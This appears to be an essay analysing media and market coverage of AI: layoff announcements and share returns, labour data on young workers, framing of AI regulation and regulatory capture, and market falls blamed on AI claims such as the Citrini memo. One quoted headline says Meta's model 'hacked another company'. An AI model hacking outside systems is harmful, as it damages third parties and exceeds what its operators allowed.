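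If investors like to hear about AI layoffs, shares should rise when companies announce them. Three sets of figures suggest that they usually don't.

| Who counted | Announcements covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, reported by Clifford | Recent layoffs that companies put down to harmless causes such as automation | Shares fell 2% on average |
| Ma and colleagues, reported in Fortune | Layoffs tied to AI at US public companies over five years | Average return close to zero |
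| CNBC, reported by briefs.co | 23 companies in the S&P 500 that tied layoffs to AI | 13 were lower on 15 May 2026 than on the day of the announcement, by about 25% on average |

CNBC's figures, which briefs.co summarises for investors, sound the most dramatic but are the weakest. The 25% is an average for only the 13 companies whose shares fell. If the other ten had risen by an average of 32.5%, the average for all 23 would be zero. The figures also cover months in which share prices moved for many other reasons. Nike was down 35% after cutting nearly 800 distribution jobs, but a cut that small can't explain why such a large company lost a third of its value. Salesforce was down 32% after cutting 4,000 jobs, but investors were selling software companies in general. In Taiwan, TechNews nevertheless asked in the headline of its report on the same figures, *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026), whether cutting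 costs with AI had become "box-office poison".

Ma's study is the largest and probably the best guide. Responses varied by company, and shares of the financial technology company Block jumped when it said it would cut staff because of AI. Ma thinks the muted average response reflects hidden costs, especially the fear that layoffs create among the remaining staff. But the average return could also be near zero because investors had already expected the cuts, or because the good news about savings on wages and the bad news about the business cancelled out.

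### What the labour statistics show

*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy, based on ADP payroll records for millions of US workers. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed jobs. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

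The 19% compares young people's employment in the most exposed occupations with what it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Between November 2022 and June 2026, it fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. For every 100 jobs at the start, the most exposed occupations therefore had about 89 at the end instead of 110, or 19% fewer. About half of that gap is growth that didn't happen, though the 19% is easy to misread as the share of jobs that young people lost.

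Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they leave out technology companies and account for higher interest rates and remote work. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

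European and Canadian evidence is just as mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

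In the Stanford data, the gap seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them. Companies announce layoffs but rarely announce that they have stopped recruiting graduates, and Challenger's count doesn't include jobs that were never advertised. Coverage based on announcements can therefore exaggerate AI's role in layoffs while missing its possible effect on hiring.

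### How outlets report mixed evidence

Editors could use the Stanford findings to reassure or alarm readers. The summary's headline pairs "No Widespread Displacement" with the widening gap. A payroll trade body used the reassuring finding in *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026), while the Cypriot general newspaper Politis used the alarming one in *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds*. The business magazine Fortune (2026), covering the study's first version, called the findings "stark" and then immediately reported that critics had pushed back.

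These headlines fit the idea that business readers get the calmer version, but others don't. In mid-2026, Bloomberg reported that the technology and finance industries were losing 28,000 jobs a month and saw AI's impact in the figures, while NBC News, a general broadcaster, reported that the heaviest users of AI were adding staff. PULSE's news roundup *The AI jobs debate just got messier* (2026) includes both headlines. Business outlets also contradict each other. The day before Axios told investors that AI was not killing the labour market, Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025) opened by linking the cuts to AI.

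The measured evidence of differences is less direct. In Denmark, Vestergaard and colleagues counted articles about employees and working life but didn't look at how those articles handled research on jobs. In a test of software that summarises evidence, *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) found that the media often swung between alarm and optimism, industry reports stressed productivity and wage growth, and academic and policy work drew more conditional conclusions. It did not compare different kinds of newspaper.

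The August revision of the Stanford study would make a good test of how business and general outlets differ in their coverage, because they all had the same findings to report. A researcher could collect every article about it and record whether the headline mentioned the lack of widespread displacement, the gap for young workers or both, and whether the article included the uncertainty about the cause.

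### Who gets to speak

Choe's February article quotes two chief executives and the strategists at UBS. The November report on PayPal, Microsoft and Volvo quotes one bank strategist. The Hill's story quotes Andy Challenger, whose firm earns its money from employers that are cutting staff. None of them quotes a worker or a union. These articles are too few to establish a pattern, but Vestergaard and colleagues had a similar impression of the Danish coverage and recommend that reporters also talk to employees, unions, customers and companies that have decided against AI.

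Reporters also look for sources on social media. In *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, Bose (2026) tried to measure whose posts about AI get the most engagement. He chose ten accounts of executives, investors and AI researchers, and ten of journalists and critics who write about the harm to workers. The first group's posts drew about three times as many likes, reposts and quotations on average. The ratio was still 2.7 after he adjusted for the first group's larger followings.

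The result is much weaker than it sounds. Bose reports that the accounts behind the posts averaged 6,747,541 followers in the first group and 725,000 in the second. Those are exactly the averages that would result if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had written 49 of the first group's 61 posts and Altman the other 12, while one journalist, Trung Phan, had written all 35 of the second group's. The study therefore probably compares two famous executives with a single writer. Bose found no significant difference when he searched X by keyword, and he couldn't reproduce the gap on Reddit.

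Workers' views on AI are easier to find than the coverage suggests. Ma and his colleagues analysed millions of employer reviews that employees had posted on Glassdoor, and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews in general. Companies whose staff felt worse about AI also tended to be less productive, though staff at struggling companies may be gloomier anyway. Ma addresses his advice to managers and investors, and presents employees' fear of losing their jobs as a cost that cancels out the gains from AI.

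## Coverage of AI regulation

In June 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft law called the Great American AI Act. It would require large AI developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would subject OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to audits twice a year. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models, which lawyers call pre-emption. Unions and consumer groups objected to the draft when it was released.

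Law360's headline, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would have led a company lawyer to expect one set of rules in place of many. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) presented the same clause as a loss to the public. Its headline was broader than its summary, which described a freeze on state laws about AI development, a narrower category than consumer protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), written for people who follow Congress, included directly under its headline a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little.

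### Five frames for a rule

Investor outlets describe AI rules in at least five ways, and one article can use several. The most familiar is to describe them as a cost. Audits, lawyers and delayed launches cost the regulated company money, and an analyst can estimate how much. When California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill on 29 September 2024, the full headline of Fortune's report, Brice's *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024), included the tech industry's description of the bill as "an innovation killer". In September 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow AI development, The Information's newsletter for dealmakers treated voluntary restraint the same way. The issue, *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, opened with the question of how the pledges would affect the two companies' share offerings.

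Regulation can also look like a handicap in competition with China. In the Fortune article *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, published on 29 July 2026, Nolan (2026) mentioned a "long held belief" that a pause would give China the advantage. She didn't endorse it, and she then cited experts who suggested a deal like nuclear arms control, with each side checking the other. The China argument is an objection only to rules that bind one country.

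The same article shows why a company might want regulation. Nolan wrote that the administration had spent two months restricting and releasing models with few rules. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another. A company in that position may find it easier to plan around a strict law than around an official's discretion. Shen similarly cited uncertainty to explain why policy news was the only AI news that reliably affected returns.

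The other two frames appeared most openly in guest essays. In *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026, Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg, warned that restricting advanced AI to a few institutions would give them control over economics, science and politics. He presented such restrictions as a barrier that protects those who already have the technology. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), published in the Financial Times on 13 April 2023, Hogarth asked governments to protect the public from the companies building advanced AI.

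A news report attributes a frame to someone, an editorial gives the newspaper's own view, and a guest essay gives the view of an outsider the newspaper chose to publish. Readers easily mix up the last two. The News International's *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz* (2026) called Zuckerberg's essay in the Journal an editorial, and an archive at Marquette University files it as one, although the Journal had printed "Mr. Zuckerberg is CEO of Meta" beneath his name. Readers who make this mistake will take Meta's position for the Journal's.

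### An investor and an executive on the opinion pages

Ian Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups when he wrote about "God-like AI" in the Financial Times. He used the term for a system that learns by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. Much of his argument was about money. In 2012 a single start-up working on human-level AI had received $23 million, and by 2023 at least eight organisations had raised $20 billion. Yet in 2021 fewer than 100 people at the main laboratories had worked on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that venture capital rewarded the race to build such systems and that he had struggled to persuade other investors to pay for alignment.

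Hogarth proposed putting narrow AI tools through something like drug approval. Work on God-like AI would move to "the Island", a secure facility cut off from outside networks, and governments would outlaw it everywhere else. Companies could sell such a system only after it was proven safe. His precedent was Cern, the physics laboratory that European governments run without a profit motive.

Ian Hogarth told readers that he owned a small stake in Anthropic and wanted to turn companies like it into a Cern-like organisation. That would probably have destroyed most of the stake's value, so on this point he was arguing against his own interest. But he also planned to keep investing in companies that worked on safety, which would benefit from strict rules. The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists holdings in the safety start-up Conjecture and the AI security company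 Lakera.

On 18 June 2023 the UK government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that Hogarth would chair the new body, which had an initial £100 million for AI safety research and later became the AI Safety Institute. He agreed to sell his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their June 2023 price, so that he could not profit from anything that happened after he took office. The appointment shows that a writer on a business paper's opinion pages can be close to public power, though the timing doesn't show that the essay won him the job.

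Zuckerberg made nearly the opposite case. He argued that the important question about superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, is who gets to use it. He asked readers to imagine that one person had a superintelligent lawyer and won cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argued, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He concluded that widely shared power keeps itself in check.

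The example works because a lawsuit has two sides and a judge between them, but it applies poorly to dangers in which attacking is easier than defending. Someone with a superintelligent biologist could release a virus, and everyone else's might still need months to make and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg partly concedes this, since he wants governments and other institutions to coordinate more closely on biological risks. On cybersecurity, he argues that the history of open-source software shows that giving everyone access makes systems safer over time.

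He also wrote that he couldn't understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. Three years earlier, Hogarth had argued that the people running the laboratories were rushing because they had persuaded themselves that the outcome would be better if their own organisation was in control. That belief is presumably what worries Zuckerberg.

Mark Zuckerberg's Journal essay was part of a campaign. A few days earlier, Meta had released an advert contrasting its optimism with the view that AI will leave everyone behind, as Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) reported. Zuckerberg also published an open letter and gave The New York Times an interview in the same week as the essay. Meta stands to gain if customers and legislators come to distrust OpenAI and Anthropic.

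Business reporters treated Zuckerberg unevenly. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed* presented the Journal essay as an economic forecast, though only two paragraphs near its end discussed jobs. He got a cooler reception in August, when he published a 6,500-word version on Meta's website. Fortune ran the Associated Press report by Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, under a headline that ended "days after his model hacked another company". Bloomberg's *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) grouped the longer essay with other manifestos that executives write to establish their company's place in the field.

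### What the AI workers asked for

On the day the Journal published Zuckerberg's essay, employees of Meta and its rivals released a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control. No company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the pace of AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement. It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day, and the software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324.

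The signatories wanted the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. A CNN story on the website of ABC11, a local television station, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), missed that distinction, reporting that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, in Hong Kong's The Standard, was milder and closer to the text. Fortune was the most exact. Nolan wrote that the statement did not ask any company to slow down now, and quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

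In this case the business magazine was more accurate than the general broadcaster. A few articles can't establish a pattern, but one plausible explanation is that investors in chipmakers need to know whether a slowdown is about to happen or has only become possible, because the two would affect chip sales very differently.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used game theory to explain the workers' problem. Suppose two laboratories would each earn $10 billion if both raced and $8 billion if both slowed down. If only one slowed down, it would earn $3 billion and its rival $14 billion. Each therefore earns more by racing, whatever the other does. Both might still prefer to give up $2 billion each for a much smaller chance of catastrophe, but they can only make that trade if somebody enforces it.

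In *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026), Semafor set the petition beside Zuckerberg's essay and wrote that he "disagreed". The two documents mostly address different questions, since he wrote about who should have superintelligence and the workers wrote about how fast it should arrive. A government could limit the speed of the largest projects and still want everyone to use the results. The two positions conflict only if pacing would in practice leave a few approved companies in charge, which Zuckerberg might well expect but did not argue in the Journal.

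### One veto in business and general outlets

California's SB 1047 allows a closer comparison, because outlets of both kinds reported Governor Gavin Newsom's veto within hours. The legislature had passed the bill in August 2024. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) explains that it covered models trained with certain amounts of computing power and aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Developers would have had to give their safety plans to the state attorney general and could have been liable for harm from models they directly controlled.

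Fortune and the Los Angeles Times both mentioned the industry's opposition to the bill in their headlines. Fortune gave the industry's argument, while the Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) named Silicon Valley as an opponent. Of the three outlets, only the public broadcaster KQED put the danger itself in its headline, with *California Blinks* describing the bill as "Aimed at Catastrophic Harms".

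The two kinds of outlet differed less in their articles than in their headlines. Brice opened with the debate over whether the bill "would save human lives or crush AI advancement", a phrase that covers both societal risk and investor risk. The Journal's news report, in the passage quoted in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *Newsom vetoes AI bill* (2024), referred to fears that AI would act in ways its designers didn't intend and cause "economic or societal damage".

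The business outlets did pay more attention to the bill's reach. Brice wrote that it would have set a de facto national standard, and the Journal wrote that it would have laid the groundwork for regulation across the country, because the top AI companies are in California. An investor in New York has reason to care about that even if the bill's safety rules do not interest them.

Their sources differed too. The Journal passage cites an unnamed person with knowledge of Newsom's thinking, who said that smaller models could be just as dangerous and that the governor hoped to work on a broader law the next year. Michigan Public (2024), a public radio station, quoted Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill and complained that the makers of extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers. *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety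 Measures* (2024), an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast, called the veto "a major blow" to efforts to rein in the industry. The Journal's source was useful for predicting the next rule, while Wiener's comments were useful for understanding what the public had lost.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry influences rules, or the officials who enforce them, to its own advantage. In AI, the charge is that the leading developers ask for safety rules because the rules would hurt newcomers more. If a licence required $50 million of testing, a company with revenue of $47 billion could easily afford it, but a start-up that had raised $40 million would have to close.

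People on both the left and the right make this charge. In The New Republic, Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) argues for regulation, but not regulation designed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The conservative Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted an Axios column about companies "begging" for limits and suggested that perhaps they only wanted to block new competitors. These writers have political commitments but, unlike Zuckerberg, no obvious commercial stake. He didn't use the term "regulatory capture" in the Journal, but his warning about concentrated power is a version of the charge that helps Meta.

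The Axios column, by Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, treated the companies' pleas as a break with history, because most businesses have always fought limits on competition. Some large exceptions support the sceptics. Philip Morris, the biggest American cigarette maker, backed the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Rivals nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, because limits on advertising make it harder to win customers from the leading brand. Zuckerberg also asked governments for new internet rules in 2019.

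The companies' record on AI bills is mixed. The simple charge that safety rules protect incumbents does not fit the best-documented fight, over SB 1047. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a newer competitor, supported it. The bill's computing threshold would also have spared small developers, and Newsom objected to that feature.

A subtler version of the argument is still plausible. A company can oppose a law that makes it liable for harm and later support a weaker one, especially if the weaker law overrides stricter state rules. The House draft of June 2026 would override such rules for three years. The Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and let the government block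 a model's release. The leading companies would be accepting a heavy burden in exchange for pre-emption, since they have the most advanced models to block.

Anthropic's position on distillation fits the charge better. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which helps rivals catch up cheaply. In July 2026 Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" in a passage Willison quoted, which also warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks. Anthropic added that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its safety concerns may be sincere, but a crackdown would also protect its sales.

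The dispute over antitrust law is the hardest to judge. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI moved to slow AI development, and Amodei gave his reasons in an essay. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories. The companies wanted an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

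A safety pact and a cartel have the same form. In the earlier example, two laboratories that agreed to slow down each gave up $2 billion. But if releasing fewer new models let them charge more, each might earn $12 billion instead of $8 billion. They would then want the agreement even if AI were harmless, and customers would pay for a pact that the companies described as a sacrifice. To tell the two apart, outsiders can look at who sets the pace, who checks compliance and what happens to prices. The staff petition looks better than a private agreement on these tests, because it asked a government to support the work and its signatories included people at start-ups, such as John Schulman of Thinking Machines.

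American companies must disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not which side they take. A business reporter could fill this gap by recording, for each bill, whether each company supported it, whether it would apply to that company, and whether it would cost smaller rivals more.

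## When a share-price fall becomes the story

When Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development in September 2026, they started an argument about rules and competition. On the next trading day it also became a market story, because technology shares fell. Several claims about AI have gone through the same loop since the start of 2025:

1. Someone publishes a claim about AI, and it circulates among investors.
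2. Share prices move.
3. Reporters who have to explain the move that day name the claim as a cause.
4. Other outlets, including general ones, cover the claim because it seems to have moved the market.
5. The coverage reaches more investors, and some of them trade on it.

The loop can run even if the claim had no effect on prices. A reporter needs only a vivid claim followed by a fall. The fall then makes the claim look credible. Someone who would ignore a gloomy blog post may pay attention after hearing that professional investors sold shares because of it.

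### A memo from June 2028

The fullest example is Citrini Research's essay about a jobs crisis in 2028, written by James van Geelen and Alap Shah, who runs an AI company. Citrini sells investment research on Substack, a newsletter platform. Van Geelen founded it in 2023, and it became the top finance newsletter there after spotting early investments in AI and weight-loss drugs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

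On Sunday 22 February 2026 they published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, about 7,000 words in the form of a memo to investors dated June 2028. Its story runs like this:

1. From early 2026, companies replace office workers with AI agents. Profits beat forecasts and share prices rise, until the S&P 500 nears 8,000 in October.
2. The companies spend their extra profit on computing, so AI improves and they lay off more people.
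3. The dismissed workers find worse-paid jobs or none, and spend less.
4. Companies that lose sales cut costs by buying more AI, which leads to more layoffs.
5. People who had looked like safe borrowers default on part of the $13 trillion of American mortgages. Software companies that private equity firms own default too, because their customers now build their own software.

In Van Geelen and Shah's scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2% by June 2028, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak. They used the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.

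The memo also discussed middlemen, giving investors particular shares to sell. Krugman describes its main example, the food delivery company DoorDash, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. In the memo, AI coding tools let dozens of developers launch rival apps within weeks. The rivals give drivers 90–95% of the delivery fee, and DoorDash's margins almost vanish.

OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reprints the preface, which describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction". The memo's early chapters have partly come true. The S&P 500 closed at about 7,620 on 14 September 2026, but the Nasdaq was far short of the 30,000 in the memo's scenario for October, and unemployment has stayed near 4%.

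The social media post that launched the memo drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). On 23 February the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 800 points, the S&P 500 lost 1.04% and software shares lost 3.82%. IBM fell 13.15% in its worst day since 2000.

By Tuesday the memo had reached publications that seldom review investment newsletters. In Entrepreneur magazine, Small (2026) asked in the headline of *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* whether the memo was to blame, then wrote in the line below that it had caused the shares it named to tank. Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, dismissed the memo as "science fiction". Fortune (2026) worried that readers were starting to take the memo as fact, although its authors had labelled it a scenario.

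### What else happened that Monday

The US Supreme Court had just struck down President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs. He responded with a new worldwide tariff of 10% and raised it to 15% hours later, before the White House went back to 10%. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the European Union and India suspended trade talks. Krugman adds that investors feared a US attack on Iran. IBM had a problem of its own because Anthropic had announced that its tools could handle Cobol, the old programming language at the core of IBM's legacy business. The Irish Times, among other outlets, mentioned the announcement in *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market*.

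Most financial reporters hedged on whether the memo caused the fall. Edwards (2026), in Fortune's *With his tariff plan in tatters*, wrote that the panic had two sources, "one real and one fictitious", and quoted the Wall Street Journal calling the memo "one of the factors". Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said the memo may have "partly caused" the fall. The Financial Times, which Edwards also quotes, was the most doubtful. It described a market where blog posts now move shares, "or at least where people think that they do", and called it "an expensive market that is looking for an excuse to fall".

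If the Financial Times was right, the memo mattered mainly as an occasion to sell. Krugman similarly compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners already anxious about the Depression and the approach of war.

The timing of the fall fits poorly with the simple explanation that the memo caused it. The memo had been public for a day when the market opened on Monday, yet Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, reports that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and rose briefly before falling. Traders who thought they had learned something important on Sunday would have sold at the opening bell. The delay suggests that they were reacting to one another, or to the growing coverage. The delay counts equally against the tariffs as the cause, since they were also known before the market opened. Sosnick, a strategist at the brokerage Interactive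 Brokers, wrote just before one o'clock that the cause of the fall "is said to be" the Citrini report, so the explanation was already common knowledge by the middle of the day.

The fall in the S&P 500 was also ordinary. The index loses 1% or more on a couple of dozen days in a typical year. It had lost 1.6% on 12 February, ten days before the memo appeared. Choe reported that investors were then selling shares in companies they thought AI would hurt.

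### Working out one day's abnormal return

An event study of that Monday can show how unusual the falls in particular shares were. The usual formula is:

AR = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return on the day and M is the market's. Researchers estimate α, the share's usual drift, and β, its usual sensitivity to the market, from the months before the event. AR, the abnormal return, is the part of R left after subtracting the return that α, β and M predict.

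A reader on the forum LessWrong listed how far the share prices of three companies in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* fell on 23 February. The betas in this table are invented but plausible, and α is zero.

| Company | Return | Assumed β | Expected return (β × −1.04%) | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | −6.60% | 1.6 | −1.66% | −4.94% |
| Mastercard | −5.77% | 0.9 | −0.94% | −4.83% |
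| American Express | −7.20% | 1.3 | −1.35% | −5.85% |
| Average | −6.52% | | −1.32% | −5.21% |

If each of these three shares typically differs from its expected return by about two percentage points on an ordinary day, their average would typically differ by about 1.2 points (2 divided by the square root of 3) if they moved independently. Card companies' shares tend to move together, so 1.6 points is more realistic. The average of −5.21% is more than three times that, so chance is a poor explanation.

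The calculation measures an unusual fall without identifying its cause, but the choice of companies provides some evidence about the cause. The memo discussed all three companies, whereas a tariff hurts firms that import goods, and neither a delivery app nor a card network imports much. Their falls are better evidence of the memo's influence than the fall in the whole index. But the LessWrong reader picked these companies because they had fallen a long way. A fair test would include every company the memo named and similar companies it left out.

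The Dow's 800-point fall can be broken down in the same way. The Dow adds up the share prices of 30 companies, and a $1 change in any of them moves the index by roughly six points. The Defiant's *Credit card stocks fall after Citrini AI report* gives American Express's price on the Tuesday as $321 and Visa's as $306, both little changed that day. American Express had therefore lost about $25 a share on Monday, or 150 points, and Visa about $14, or nearly 90. Together, these two card companies from the memo account for about 30% of the Dow's fall. IBM is also in the Dow, and its 13% fall removed many more points, but IBM was affected by the Cobol news.

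Even if the memo caused the whole 1.04% fall in the S&P 500, investors could still have thought its scenario very unlikely. In that scenario the index drops 38%, so to justify the fall, investors would only have had to raise its probability by about 2.7 percentage points (1.04 divided by 38, ignoring the wait until 2028).

### The rebuttals

Two days after the memo, the trading firm Citadel Securities sent clients a reply by its strategist Frank Flight, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It copies the memo's format and starts with the actual unemployment rate, 4.28%.

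The first is about speed. Job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and surveys showed a stable share of people using generative AI daily at work. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, and then level off as the remaining potential users have less to gain. These facts are stronger evidence against a collapse in 2026 than against one in 2028.

Flight also argues that computing would become too expensive. Suppose an AI system can do the job of an $80,000 analyst with $30,000 of computing. If employers rush to switch and their demand for chips and power triples the cost, the system costs $90,000 and the remaining analysts keep their jobs. This limits job losses only while computing is scarce, and the effect weakens if chips and models become cheaper faster than demand grows.

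Flight's most technical argument comes from national accounts. Everything an economy produces counts as somebody's spending, on consumption, investment, government services or net exports, so output can't surge while total spending collapses. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show who does the spending. In the memo, companies spend heavily on computing while households cut back, and measured output could hold up for a while as most people became poorer. Flight replies that owners of capital also spend and invest their profits, and that democratic governments would step in before things got that bad.

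Krugman reached the same conclusion with a different argument. He could think of no financial crisis caused by technology wiping out an industry. If AI makes some goods cheaper, their buyers have more to spend elsewhere. He allowed for an exception if the losers carry so much debt that they have to cut their spending by more than the winners raise theirs, but he saw no evidence for it. The memo's scenario is close to that exception, since its crisis arrives when laid-off professionals stop paying their mortgages. The dispute therefore depends on how heavily such people have borrowed and how fast they would lose their income, and neither side measured these.

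Robert Armstrong, a Financial Times columnist, first leaned towards the critics and then, as Lichtenberg reports, argued that a subtler version of the scenario might hold up. He drew on the Engels' pause, a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when output per person in Britain grew while wages stood still. A repeat would hurt workers for decades without a crash. It would also raise profits, at least at first, so it might never produce the kind of share-price fall that gets a claim about AI into the news.

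Lichtenberg wrote in Fortune that Citadel Securities "systematically debunks" the memo, and the headline used the word "demolishes". Both descriptions overstate how far a few months of data can refute a scenario set in 2028. Flight had addressed his note to institutional clients, and most of the public heard of it only because the press was already covering the memo.

### Three other falls

Reporters have told at least three other market falls in the same way.

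| Date | Claim that reporters named | Price moves | Other news at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–20 August 2025 | Sam Altman's remark about a bubble, and an MIT report that 95% of companies saw no return on generative AI | Nvidia −3.5%, Palantir nearly −10% | Long-running worry about high share prices |
| Early February 2026 | Anthropic's new tool for legal work | Software shares lost almost $1 trillion in seven days | Alphabet's higher spending plans, a weak forecast from the chip designer Arm |
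| 14 September 2026 | Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace | S&P 500 −0.48%, Nasdaq −0.56% | Costly oil, rising bond yields, an expected rise in interest rates |

These are all "AI fears", but they contradict each other. In August 2025 investors worried that AI earned too little. In February 2026 they worried that it worked well enough to ruin other companies, and in September that its makers might slow down on purpose. Investors had mostly been changing their minds about who would make money from AI, but someone who skimmed a year of headlines could conclude that they thought it was dangerous.

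U.S. tech stocks fell on a Tuesday in August 2025, although Altman had compared the mood to the dotcom boom late in the previous week and investors could have sold on Monday. Nolan (2025) was careful about the cause in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI*, writing that the MIT report seemed to have sparked the fall "in part" and that Altman's comments had "potentially deepened" it. The headline puts Altman first and leaves out these hedges. MIT's researchers had blamed poor returns from AI on how companies adopted it rather than on the models, which is a problem for managers more than for chipmakers.

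Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path*, trace the tech sell-off of early February 2026 to a four-paragraph launch announcement from Anthropic. They point out that leading software makers such as ServiceNow and Salesforce had not missed their earnings targets or reported losing customers to AI. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told them that a sell-off like this "self-perpetuates" because falling prices prompt other people to sell. Small announcements kept moving shares that month, including one from a tiny company that used to sell karaoke products and now offered AI for logistics, according to the Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor republished.

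Investors had little other information. The Irish Times cites a Goldman Sachs finding that 70% of S&P 500 companies had mentioned AI on their earnings calls, but only two had quantified its effect on their earnings.

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday in September 2026, after alarming demonstrations of what AI models could do in cyberattacks, and Altman backed him. At midday on Monday, CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq was down about 1% and that the calls had "sparked" a global sell-off. By the close, the Nasdaq had recovered nearly half that loss. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) used "sink" for a 0.48% fall in the S&P 500, about as much as the index moves on an ordinary day.

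Other news could easily account for a fall of that size. Brent crude was above $105 a barrel, the yield on 30-year government bonds had reached 5.38%, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at 88%. But Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, found Nvidia down more than 3% that morning and Intel, AMD and Marvell down 5% to 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. Expensive oil doesn't obviously explain that split, but a slowdown in AI might. Luria told her that the big cloud companies could stop building data centres and keep profiting from the ones they had, whereas Nvidia depends on their spending.

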